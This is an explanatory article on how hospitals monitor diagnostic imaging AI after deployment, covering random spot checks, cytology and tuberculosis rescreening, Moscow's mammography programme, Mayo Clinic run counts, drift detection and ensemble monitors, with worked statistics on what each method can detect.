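Most US laboratories that measure their sensitivity by rescreening report figures well above 95%, according to *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009). Large blinded studies put it at about 80%. The figures differ mainly because rescreening also misses abnormal smears. In an earlier trial that the paper cites, rescreeners found only 30% of the missed smears with at least slightly abnormal cells, and none of those with more serious abnormalities.

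When recheckers miss abnormal smears, a laboratory overestimates its own sensitivity. Suppose a laboratory receives 1,000 abnormal smears and its readers find 800 of them, a sensitivity of 80%. A random tenth of the negative slides includes 20 of the 200 missed smears, and a rechecker with 30% sensitivity finds six. Each of these represents ten slides, so the laboratory estimates that it missed 60 smears and that its sensitivity is 800 / 860, or 93%. Without weighting the six by ten, it would get 800 / 806, or 99%.

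Such a check is also poor at revealing a decline in sensitivity. If a cytotechnologist reads 10,000 smears a year, of which 3% are abnormal, at 90% sensitivity she misses 30. The random tenth includes three of them, and the rechecker finds about one. If her sensitivity falls to 80%, the rechecker finds about two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Rapid prescreening gets round part of the problem because it comes first. Renshaw and colleagues studied 51,792 smears at McGill University Health Center in Montreal. One cytotechnologist looked at each slide for 45 to 90 seconds and recorded on a separate sheet whether it needed review. Another then screened it fully without knowing the first answer, and pathologists settled the abnormal and disputed cases. Since the full screening found many abnormal smears, the researchers could count how many of them the quick look had missed,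 and correct for it:

corrected miss rate = measured miss rate × 100 / sensitivity of the quick look in per cent.

For instance, if the quick look finds half of the abnormal smears, the true miss rate is twice the measured one. The earlier estimate of how many bleeds both an AI and the radiology reports had missed used the same reasoning, and both calculations assume that the two readers' errors are independent. By this method, the laboratory's sensitivity was 85% in the first eight months and 88% in the next eight. Individual cytotechnologists ranged from 64% to 100%. Some of that range may be chance, because one of them read only 281 smears, which would include about nine abnormal ones at the laboratory's usual rate of about 3%.

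The researchers also tested whether a laboratory could do without the second reading. In the first period, cytotechnologists who labelled more smears abnormal tended to have higher sensitivity, with a correlation of 0.83, but the correlation fell to 0.28 in the second period. The researchers suggest that such indirect measures work best in a laboratory that is doing badly, because many errors affect the totals more than a few do.

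*Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh cervical screening programme, explains that experts recommended rechecking every negative slide for 60 seconds instead of fully rereading 10% of them, because the quick check was as good at preventing missed cases. By 1999, every laboratory in Wales and 96% of those in England used a rapid review. At the invented hospital, spending one minute on each of the month's 9,415 AI-negative scans would take 157 hours, about one full-time job, and many scans can't be read in a minute.

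At least two Welsh laboratories also mixed known positive slides into the ones for review, to test whether the reviewers would notice them. Hospitals could easily do the same in a spot check of AI. If staff add 20 scans with confirmed disease to the list and the experts overlook five, the hospital's count of cases the AI missed is probably too low. The added scans have to be about as difficult as the ones the AI misses, because easier scans would make the experts look better than they are.

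### Blind rechecking of tuberculosis slides

Tuberculosis programmes use a method closer to the random spot check. In many countries, technicians diagnose the disease by looking for bacteria in a sputum smear, and a more experienced reader rechecks a random sample of each laboratory's slides. Another reader settles disagreements. The sample contains both positive and negative slides, and international guidelines from 2002 recommend that the rechecker not know the original results. This avoids one weakness of the American smear rule, under which the rechecker knows that a colleague has read every slide as negative.

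The guidelines base the sample size on the share of slides that are positive and the number of negative slides a year. Suppose 10% of a laboratory's slides are positive and it reports 1,000 negatives a year. The laboratory should find at least 80% of the positive slides that an expert would find. If it finds only 80%, about 28 of its negatives are wrong, and a random sample of 101 negatives has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 2.5% of its slides are positive, about six negatives are wrong, and the sample must include about 390 negatives for the same 95% chance.

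The first plan needs only eight or nine slides a month but, as in any plan with an acceptance number of zero, a single error is enough for a laboratory to fail. A laboratory that finds 90% of the positive slides will still have at least one error in its sample more than 70% of the time. One error is a good reason to visit the laboratory, but it doesn't show that the work there is poor.

### Eighty mammograms a month in Moscow

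Moscow's health department began testing AI across its public radiology departments in 2020. Andreychenko, Logunova and colleagues (2022) describe in *A methodology for selection and quality control of the radiological computer vision* how the department chose among 40 products from 21 developers. Only 15 were accurate enough to go on to live scans after testing on sets of 100 local examinations, half of them with disease. The team then tried two examinations from each machine and found that the AI couldn't process images from 11% of CT scanners, 29% of X-ray machines and 32% of mammography units. Both tests used selected cases rather than random samples.

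Once a product was live, staff counted its technical defects every month, or every week while more than 10% of examinations had them. They disconnected software whose defects persisted. An expert also audited a sample of cases, but the paper gives no results from that audit. The programme later formalised its approach in *Methodology for testing and monitoring artificial intelligence-based software for medical diagnostics* (Vasiliev, Vlazimirsky and colleagues, 2023), where technical and clinical monitoring are separate stages and developers refine the software after doctors give feedback.

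In August 2026, Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues reported results from random expert reviews of a program that looks for signs of breast cancer, in *Implementation of an artificial intelligence-based system for mammography*. The program analysed 429,027 mammograms over 25 months. Computers checked all of them for technical defects, and one expert radiologist reviewed 80 cases in each of six months, the number the Moscow team had earlier calculated for finding technical defects. The expert judged whether the AI had marked the right place and whether it had interpreted it correctly. The clinical score, an average of the two, rose from 54.4% to 80.4% while the developers released six updates.

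Chance is unlikely to explain the whole rise. If the score were a simple proportion, 80% of 80 cases would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and the 26-point difference between the two scores would have a margin of about 14. The real margins may be somewhat smaller because the score is an average that can include partly correct cases. But the programme required more than 80% before adoption, and the final score of 80.4% is too close to that limit, given its margin of error, to show that the true score was above it.

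It is also hard to tell how much of the rise came from the software. The expert assessed the AI's answers rather than reading the mammograms blind, so automation bias could have raised every score. If the expert became more lenient over the two years, or got used to the way the program marks images, the score would rise without any improvement in the AI. A second reader for even a quarter of the cases would have given some idea of how large this effect was. Vasilev and colleagues acknowledge the risk of observer bias, and say their design can't separate the effect of the updates from changes in the patients and the way departments worked.

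The mix of cases is another difficulty. The reviewed sample was split 75:25 between two classes, though the paper doesn't specify which was larger. Radiologists rated only 2.3% of the full set of mammograms as suspicious or highly suggestive of cancer. A simple random sample of 80 would have included about two of these, so the team must have balanced the sample. This sensibly gives the expert more cancers to judge, but the score then reflects the sample's mix of cases rather than the AI's performance in routine work. Suppose the AI scored 60% on suspicious mammograms and 87% on the others. It would score 80% overall if a quarter of the sample were suspicious, 67% if three-quarters were, and 86% on the full set. Separate scores for each class would avoid the problem.

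Four of the paper's 12 authors work for the company that makes the program. According to the paper, these four supplied information about the software and took no part in conducting the study or analysing and interpreting the data, but all 12 authors wrote the manuscript. An independent team might have put more weight on how narrowly the program passed, though the company's involvement does not make the numbers wrong.

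### What replaced the reviews

After adoption, the programme stopped drawing random samples for the expert. Each month, a computer compared the AI's category for every mammogram with the radiologist's, on the standard breast imaging scale, and the expert reviewed only the critical discrepancies. Over nine months and 547,909 mammograms, these occurred in an average of 0.08% of mammograms, or roughly 50 a month. The expert agreed with the radiologist in about half of these cases and with the AI in about a third.

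The new method covers every mammogram with less expert work than before, and it evidently finds some errors by radiologists. But it can't reveal a cancer that both the AI and the radiologist missed, whereas the random reviews could have included one. Vasilev and colleagues compare the 50% agreement between the expert and the radiologists with the usual variation between readers. The comparison is misleading because the expert saw only cases in which the radiologist and the AI had disagreed sharply.

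The 0.08% rate of critical discrepancies is surprisingly low. In its last test on 100 selected mammograms, the AI had a specificity of 91%. If that held in routine use, it would wrongly flag about 9% of healthy women, more than 100 times that rate. Either most disagreements are too mild to count as critical, the AI does much better on routine mammograms, or radiologists often adopt its answer. If they often adopt its answer, the discrepancy rate could stay low even as the AI got worse.

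### Seventeen algorithms at the Mayo Clinic

The Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, has put 17 radiology algorithms of its own into clinical use. Together they run more than 10,000 times a week. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe what the team learned after it stepped up its monitoring in spring 2024. Most of the problems it reports came to light without anyone checking whether the AI's answers were right:

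| Problem | How staff noticed it | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Software that maps nerve fibres stopped running | Weekly run count fell to zero | The name of a scan series had changed, so the images no longer reached the software |
| Software that outlines the prostate stopped running | Weekly run count fell to zero | A change in the hospital's computer systems |
| Users handled far more body-composition results than usual | Weekly count of user actions | A new user was responding to results they did not need |
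| Software that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept failing | Error reports from specialists, then an annual review | Very large images from new CT scanners |
| Software that aligns PET scans with other images worked with too few tracers | Annual request for user feedback | Users wanted a wider range than the software supported |

Of these tools, only the artery software had a problem that surfaced through people working on individual cases. When it failed, specialists had to draw the outlines from scratch, and the median time to finish a case rose from 19 to 44 minutes. They reported the failures one by one, but each looked different. The team found the pattern only after pooling a year of cases and comparing the scans that had failed with those that had not. Nearly all the failures came from images with unusually many pixels or very thin slices. The team stopped sending such images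 to the software and began developing a new model.

A random spot check would not have detected that the first two programs had stopped running, because scans that the AI never processed do not enter the sample. The run counts were enough to detect it, since both programs normally ran about 30 times a week and a week at zero was easy to notice. Before the team introduced this monitoring, it often learned of missing results from radiologists who were waiting for them.

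Cook and colleagues describe no random checks against reference labels. Some of the algorithms have less need for them because they outline organs, take measurements or process images, and specialists correct several of the outlines as part of their normal work. For three algorithms, the team keeps the corrected versions and uses them to study where the AI went wrong. This gives the hospital a reference label for every case with almost no extra work, although a specialist who starts from the AI's outline may leave small errors in place. Hospitals can't get labels this way for software that looks for a rare disease, because nobody corrects a scan on which the AI has marked nothing.

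### How many hospitals check at all

Regular checking was uncommon when researchers last asked radiologists about it. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 58.4% of 185 respondents were not comparing the AI's diagnoses with the radiologists'. Ten of the 16 radiologists they interviewed in 2024 were not monitoring any AI, and much of the other six's experience of comparing results with old reports came from trials before deployment. Only one of the 16 described using software to extract the diagnoses from the reports.

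These figures may be out of date, because hospitals have adopted more AI since then. By 2023, 54% of the NHS organisations in a UK census were using AI tools in clinical practice. The interviews suggest why checking lags behind. The most common complaint was a lack of time and money, and one radiologist had done the work unpaid. Another said that the vendor had offered no suggestions for monitoring and that nobody had defined what counts as an adverse event for AI. Several wanted hospitals to give someone protected time to lead the work.

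Some departments ask radiologists to record cases the AI got wrong, in a shared folder or through a form they open with a QR code. A local lead reviews the cases and tells colleagues and the vendor what went wrong. One radiologist found that people stop reporting errors unless they regularly hear what happened to their earlier reports.

### Has a random check caught a real decline?

None of the studies described here shows a random spot check catching a real decline in a diagnostic AI in routine use, and in Moscow the expert's score went up. Random checks have found errors that were probably there all along. In the London study, a random sample of AI-negative scans contained three missed blood clots, and at the Mayo Clinic's leukaemia laboratory a random recheck found a case that lacked a common marker.

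The nearest thing to a detected decline comes from Moscow too, but from a fixed test rather than a random check. The team ran the mammography program on a set of 100 mammograms, half of them from women with confirmed breast cancer, and repeated the test after major updates:

| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 84% | 70% | 77% |
| Second | 78% | 71% | 74% |
| Third | 86% | 78% | 81% |
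| Fourth | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| Fifth | 90% | 81% | 85% |
| Sixth | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Seventh | 88% | 91% | 90% |

Between the fifth and sixth tests, sensitivity fell by nine percentage points. Accuracy was 12% below the developer's claim, more than the 10% that the programme allowed. After another update, the results recovered. The set had only 50 cancers, so nine points represents four or five women, and the new version may not have been worse for patients in general. Still, the test gave the team a reason to question an update without waiting for new cancers to appear.

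The lack of an example from random checks is weak evidence against them, because few hospitals do them and those that do often use small samples. Suppose 20 of the 80 women in each Moscow review had cancer, and the expert raised the alarm if the AI missed five or more. If the AI's sensitivity stayed at 90%, a review would raise a false alarm 4% of the time. If it fell to 80%, a review would detect the fall 37% of the time. The expert made only six reviews in just over two years, so a fall lasting a few months could easily have begun and ended between two of them.

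## Which failures do random checks miss, and what else can catch them?

Random spot checks measure average performance, which barely changes when a failure affects few patients or lasts only a few days. They also miss errors that the reviewers make too. Signals that don't require reference labels can reveal some of these failures sooner, but they show only that something has changed, and the change may be harmless.

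### A failure in one small group

Suppose the invented AI's sensitivity falls to 50% in 5% of patients, perhaps those scanned on one old machine, and stays at 90% in everyone else. Overall sensitivity is then 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 50% = 88%. A check of 80 random cases includes about four patients from this group, but only one check in 25 includes a group member with the disease. If staff label 500 random scans a month and investigate when they find three missed cases in a month, they will take 43 months on average to react, the same as for any other fall in overall sensitivity to 88%.

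Staff who suspect the right group can find the fault much sooner. If they check eight diseased patients from the group and investigate when the AI has missed three or more, they have an 86% chance of detecting the fault and a 4% chance of a false alarm. Finding eight such patients means labelling about 800 scans, the group's entire output for seven weeks. But nobody knows in advance which group will fail, and repeating the check for 20 groups would mean labelling 16,000 scans, with a 54% chance of at least one false alarm.

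Evidence about AI in breast screening builds up slowly because screening finds few cancers. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography AI alongside normal screening at 12 London sites without letting it influence care. In about two months it read 9,266 examinations, but these included only 73 cancers found by screening, too few to compare groups of women. The researchers estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per group, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. The number of cancers agrees with Buderer's formula, but the number of examinations looks too low. In their larger set of past mammograms, screening found cancer in 0.76% of women, so 150 to 200 cancers would take about 20,000 to 26,000 examinations.

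The same difficulty affects comparisons between devices. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested one commercial AI on three devices in a Swiss screening programme. The 22,673 examinations included 130 cancers, an average of about 43 per device. With 43 cancers, a sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

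Staff can count the AI's flags in each group across every scan, because counting them needs no labels. Kelly and colleagues found that their AI flagged 10.9% of examinations from a newer model of mammography machine and 6.3% from an older one by the same manufacturer. In the invented hospital, a group with 500 scans a month normally has about 29 flags. If specificity in the group fell from 95% to 85%, there would be 79. But if sensitivity fell to 50%, there would be 27, which is too close to the usual number for anyone to notice.

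### A fault that ends before the next check

Suppose a technical fault makes the invented AI flag nobody for three days and then clears, so the AI misses about nine extra patients. If staff check 500 randomly chosen scans from that month and investigate if they find at least three missed cases, the fault raises the chance of an investigation only from 1.4% to 7%. But the number of flags drops from about 20 a day to zero, so anyone counting them will notice on the first day.

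The share of scans that an AI flags depends on the prevalence p, the sensitivity S and the specificity C:

share flagged = p × S + (1 − p)(1 − C).

At 1% prevalence, a change in specificity moves the total 99 times as much as an equal change in sensitivity, so the count is a good indicator of lost sensitivity only when specificity changes too:

| Change | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags a month |
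|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 95% | 585 |
| All scores rise | 95% | 85% | 1,580 |
| All scores fall | 70% | 99% | 169 |
| The AI misses more disease | 50% | 95% | 545 |
| The AI misses more disease and flags 40 more healthy patients | 50% | 94.6% | 585 |

Chance alone would nearly always keep the total between 515 and 655. A new scanner setting may well raise or lower the scores of healthy and diseased patients together, which moves the total far outside that range. Real totals also vary with prevalence and the mix of patients, so a hospital needs wider limits.

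### The mammography upgrade in Scotland

A software upgrade to breast-screening machines in Grampian, in north-east Scotland, tripled an AI's recall rate, which is the share of women flagged to be called back for further tests. Researchers ran the commercial AI on 55,916 stored examinations from 2016 to 2019, so its results did not affect anyone's care. The examinations came from five machines of the same model. Four received new software during that period, on different dates, while the AI stayed the same.

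After the upgrades, the AI's monthly recall rate jumped from 8–13% to 24–39%. The first human reader's rate stayed in about the same range, so a sudden change in the women screened was unlikely to be the cause. The researchers noticed the problem without using reference labels. They then checked the technical information stored with each image and found that the jumps coincided with the new software.

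The Royal College of Radiologists appears to combine two problems when it describes the AI as flagging nearly half of the examinations after the upgrade. The AI flagged 47.7% of examinations over the whole period at the vendor's original threshold, and about 82% of those examinations came from machines with the old software. The vendor then set a stricter threshold for the site, and the tripling appeared at that threshold.

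Correcting the fault did require labels. The vendor calculated separate thresholds for the old and new software, which brought the overall recall rate down to 13%. The researchers had to supply 35 extra cancer cases for the calculation because so few examinations from the upgraded machines showed cancer.

Kelly and colleagues used the recall rate in the same way in London, because the women's outcomes were not yet available. After two weeks, the AI's rate was 11.3% at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The team wanted the AI's rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. After they adjusted the threshold, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The first reader's rate was now 4.7% at both services, so the second service was still well above the target. The figures also varied so much from week to week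 that a small drift would have been hard to detect. Even a normal recall rate would not have proved that the AI was working properly, because a stricter threshold removes correct flags along with false ones.

### A rare but grave error

Some errors matter even if they happen once in 10,000 scans, such as when the AI misses a large bleed because of an unusual implant. The invented hospital would have one such error a month. A monthly sample of 500 scans would have a 5% chance of including it, so staff would wait 20 months on average to find the first one. By the rule of three, they would need to check 30,000 scans without finding such an error to show that it happens less than once in 10,000.

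Incident reports are more useful for catching errors that random checks miss. They cannot provide an error rate, but a hospital can act on a potentially fatal error without one. The Royal College counts an event as an adverse incident if it injured someone, nearly did so, or affected their diagnosis or treatment. It tells departments to report such events to the British regulator independently of the vendor, and suggests using its register of AI products to find other hospitals with the same software. If 100 hospitals each had one such error a month and staff reported only 5% of them, there would still be about five reports a month to compare. But staff can report an error only after somebody notices it, and if the AI did not flag a scan, that may not happen until the patient becomes ill.

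### Errors that the reviewers share

If experts overlook the same faint abnormality as the AI, the spot check counts the AI's miss as a correct negative. Kelly and colleagues give an idea of how much this can matter. They followed 115,973 women for 39 months after a mammogram. The AI's sensitivity was 91% when measured against the cancers that screening had found at the time, but 54% when cancers that surfaced later were included. The AI had flagged only about a quarter of the 1,125 later cancers, so both the AI and the radiologists had missed roughly 840.

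Many of these cancers were probably impossible to see at the time. In Grampian, readers re-examined the earlier mammograms of 86 women whose cancers had appeared between screening rounds, and in 68 they found nothing even in hindsight. The AI's sensitivity to visible cancer is therefore probably well above 54%, but a check against the radiologists' original decisions would have given 91%, with no indication that this might be too high.

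Waiting for patients' later diagnoses is the most dependable but slowest way to find shared errors. It is quicker to compare the AI's diagnoses with those of other software.

### A second opinion from five other models

Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University built an "ensembled monitoring model" for AI that detects bleeding in the skull. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* reports their test of it on 2,919 head scans. The monitor is five models of different designs, all trained to detect bleeds. Each reads the same scan as the hospital's AI, and the share that agree with the AI indicates how far to trust its answer. The radiologist can proceed with more confidence if all five agree, but should look again or ask a colleague if few do. The monitor needs only the AI's final answer, so it works with commercial products whose internal workings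 are secret.

In their later policy brief, Fang and colleagues report that warnings about positive results improved accuracy at every prevalence they considered, and that the gains substantially outweighed the needless warnings. Warnings about negative results helped modestly when bleeds were common, but the needless warnings often outweighed the improvement when bleeds were rare. The monitor performed best with four or five models. Its performance also differed by sex, age and race, so it may itself work less well in some small groups.

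The invented AI can illustrate the trouble with negative results. Suppose the five models disagree with it on six of its ten missed cases each month and on 3% of its correct negatives. Radiologists would get 288 warnings a month, 282 of them needless. That could interrupt their work too often, but the flagged scans would be useful for an audit. Reviewers would find one missed case per 48 flagged scans, compared with one per 940 in a random sample of AI-negative scans.

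Counting the warnings without reviewing the scans would reveal much less. If the AI's sensitivity fell from 90% to 60%, the monthly total would rise only from 288 to about 306, which is close to the variation of about 17 that typically occurs by chance.

The monitor also does little to catch the errors that reviewers share. Fang and colleagues report that when it was wrong, the scan typically showed a very subtle bleed or something that closely resembled one, and radiologists find those difficult too. A change in the scanner could also cause errors in all six models at once. The monitor needs no labels once it is running, but its developers need labelled scans to train it for each new disease.

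### Several signals on one dashboard

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of a system that tracks the images, the AI's answers and readers' agreement with those answers. "Federated" means that each hospital processes its own images and shares only summary results. The trial was a simulation at two NHS trusts, in which two commercial products analysed stored chest X-rays, 898 at one trust and 564 at the other. Results reached the system's dashboard in 20 seconds on average.

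To monitor the images, the system converted each X-ray into a list of numbers and marked those far from the rest. It marked 78 of the 898, and the researchers report that 90% of these had a real problem with image quality, such as poor positioning. But they set the distance limit close to the 90th percentile of the same images, so the system would mark slightly under a tenth of almost any batch, whether the images were good or bad.

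The researchers made CUSUM charts of how often each AI product reported each finding, adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The charts were designed to detect a doubling or halving of the odds. Four signalled, for findings such as calcium in the aorta. Each chart had about a 5% chance of signalling when nothing had changed. If the two products covered 40 findings between them, there would be 80 charts, and chance alone would be expected to produce four signals. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the signals may be due to chance.

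The third signal concerns shared errors. Four readers at each trust accepted or rejected the AI's results on 180 X-rays, over ten sessions in three months. Agreement with the AI stayed level at one trust. At the other, it rose from about 70% to 83%, according to the researchers' statistical model. The rise could reflect automation bias, or the readers may have learned when the AI is right. The researchers say they cannot distinguish the two without knowing the correct answers.

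The researchers could not examine the other signals at the trust where agreement rose, because the system had deleted the raw data after 30 days. They also did not measure diagnostic accuracy at either site. Some of them work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform. The trial shows that hospitals can run such a system, but not that they can use its signals to detect an AI that has started to fail.

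### Rerunning a fixed test set

A hospital can also keep a set of old scans with known answers and rerun the AI on them after every update, as the Moscow programme did with its 100 mammograms. The images and labels stay the same, so if the AI's answer for a scan changes, the software or its settings must have changed. Half of the scans can show disease, which makes even a small set informative. Once experts have labelled the set, each rerun costs almost nothing, so a hospital could repeat it every night to catch short-lived software faults.

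Testing both versions of the AI on the same patients also removes much of the effect of chance. Suppose a set includes 50 diseased patients, and an update reduces the number the AI finds from 45 to 40. If the new version misses five patients the old one found and finds none the old one missed, that is fairly strong evidence that the new version is worse. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all five would be losses only one time in 32.

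A fixed set of labelled scans cannot reveal a change in the patients or the scanners. In Grampian, the AI's recall rate on new mammograms tripled after the scanner upgrade, but the AI had not changed, so its results on a set of older mammograms would have stayed the same. Staff can add scans from an upgraded machine, but they have to label them first. They should also withhold the set from the vendor, who could otherwise adjust the software to do well on those particular scans.

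### Does a change in the images mean lost accuracy?

Statistical tests can compare recent images with older ones. Software first reduces each image to a list of numbers. The test measures how far apart the two batches are, then shuffles images between them many times to estimate how large a difference arises by chance. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a difference as large as the real one, the test signals a change.

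In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020. A test that combined the images with the AI's outputs detected the change caused by the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, after a delay. The AI's average area under the curve across 14 findings barely changed, so the hospital would have received an alarm without any measurable loss of overall accuracy.

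The average may have hidden some losses in performance. When the researchers artificially raised the share of patients from one hospital, the overall scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for individual findings changed more. The researchers also used a computer to extract their reference labels from radiology reports, and those labels could have become less accurate during the pandemic.

The tests detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but patients over 65 had to increase by 30% before the tests signalled. The combined test detected a 40% increase in men when each batch had 4,000 images, but with 500 it missed every increase the researchers tried, up to 50%. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays, and a short fault would be over by then.

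Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, examined more directly whether such alarms predict harm. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them, and ran two publicly available models on the altered images. A test on the models' internal representation of the images raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and a test on their outputs did so in 52%.

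They then constructed a change that could not do any harm. The last layer of each model calculates its outputs z from the internal representation h, a list of 1,024 numbers, as

z = Wh + b,

where W and b are fixed. If a change δ satisfies Wδ = 0, then W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b, and the outputs stay the same. With only a few outputs and 1,024 numbers, there are about a thousand independent directions in which h can change without any effect. The researchers made six changes of this kind. The test on the internal representation signalled every time, although the models' answers had not changed. The test on the outputs never signalled.

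The researchers also tried to predict the harm from the altered images, measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true answer. Guessing the average harm gave a typical error of 0.0148. Using the shift in the models' average predicted probability to predict the harm reduced this error to 0.0068, but the tests on the internal representation did no better than guessing the average.

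Measuring harm as a loss in the area under the curve reversed the ranking. The internal representation then gave the best predictions, and the average probability did worse than guessing. Whether an alarm predicts harm therefore depends partly on how the hospital defines harm. The Brier score also favours signals based on probabilities, because it is calculated from the same probabilities.

All the changes were artificial, and neither of the two models reached the minimum accuracy the researchers had set beforehand. But two other models, which were more accurate, gave the same result for harmless changes, so low accuracy is unlikely to explain that result. Badea and colleagues did not test how well any signal predicts missed cases of a rare disease, which the invented hospital would most like to know.

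### When the images and the flags stay the same

The opposite problem is a fall in accuracy that no label-free signal can detect. Concept shift can cause this even when the images stay the same. Suppose doctors adopt a broader definition of the disease, and 50 more patients a month now count as having it. The AI was not designed to find these patients and flags none of them. It still produces the same 585 flags, but its sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 60% (90 out of 150). A fixed test set with its old labels would not reveal this either, so experts have to label cases by the new definition.

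A fall in sensitivity to a rare disease is almost as hard to detect when the images do change. If patients start coming to the invented hospital at an earlier stage of disease, only about 1% of its images will look different, and the smallest change Kore and colleagues tried was 5%. If the AI then finds half of these patients instead of 90%, it will flag 545 scans a month, which is within the normal range.

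None of the studies here documents such a fall in a diagnostic AI in routine use. This gives little reassurance, because a hospital could detect one only by collecting labels, and few hospitals do so regularly.

### Continuous alarms or labelled outcomes?

Researchers disagree about how much to rely on signals that don't need labels. Fang and colleagues want continuous monitoring to be a core part of using AI in healthcare, and suggest that policymakers require vendors to make it possible. They argue that looking back over small labelled samples gives only a partial view of performance. Kore and colleagues agree that hospitals must measure performance, but point out that labels can take months to arrive and that the change a hospital is looking for may also affect computer-generated labels. They would use a cheap test of the images to decide when to pay for expensive labelling.

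Badea and colleagues argue that not every alarm is evidence that the AI has got worse. They consider a change in the internal representation a reason to investigate the scanner or image processing, but would require evidence of harm before withdrawing or recalibrating the AI. Dolin and colleagues likewise propose separate tests for changed data and for lost performance. Their test for changed inputs assumes that the relation between images and diagnoses has stayed the same, which they concede is usually impossible to verify in practice without testing it explicitly.

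Much of the disagreement disappears if an alarm only brings the next labelled check forward. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often alarms are real and how many scans each check requires. Suppose an alarm comes as soon as the invented AI's sensitivity falls to 80%, and the hospital is still willing to review 500 scans to prevent one missed case. An immediate check of 7,800 scans would prevent about 22 more missed cases than waiting for the five-monthly check, so it would be worthwhile only if roughly 70% of alarms were real. The plan described earlier, which concentrates 1,000 reviews on the AI-negative scans most likely to be missed cases, would be worthwhile if one alarm in six were real. If alarms are as indiscriminate as the ones Badea and colleagues tested, a hospital should respond with the smaller check.

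The hospital should make its scheduled checks even when there has been no alarm. If it postponed them because the images and flag rate looked normal, it would have no protection against failures that change neither.
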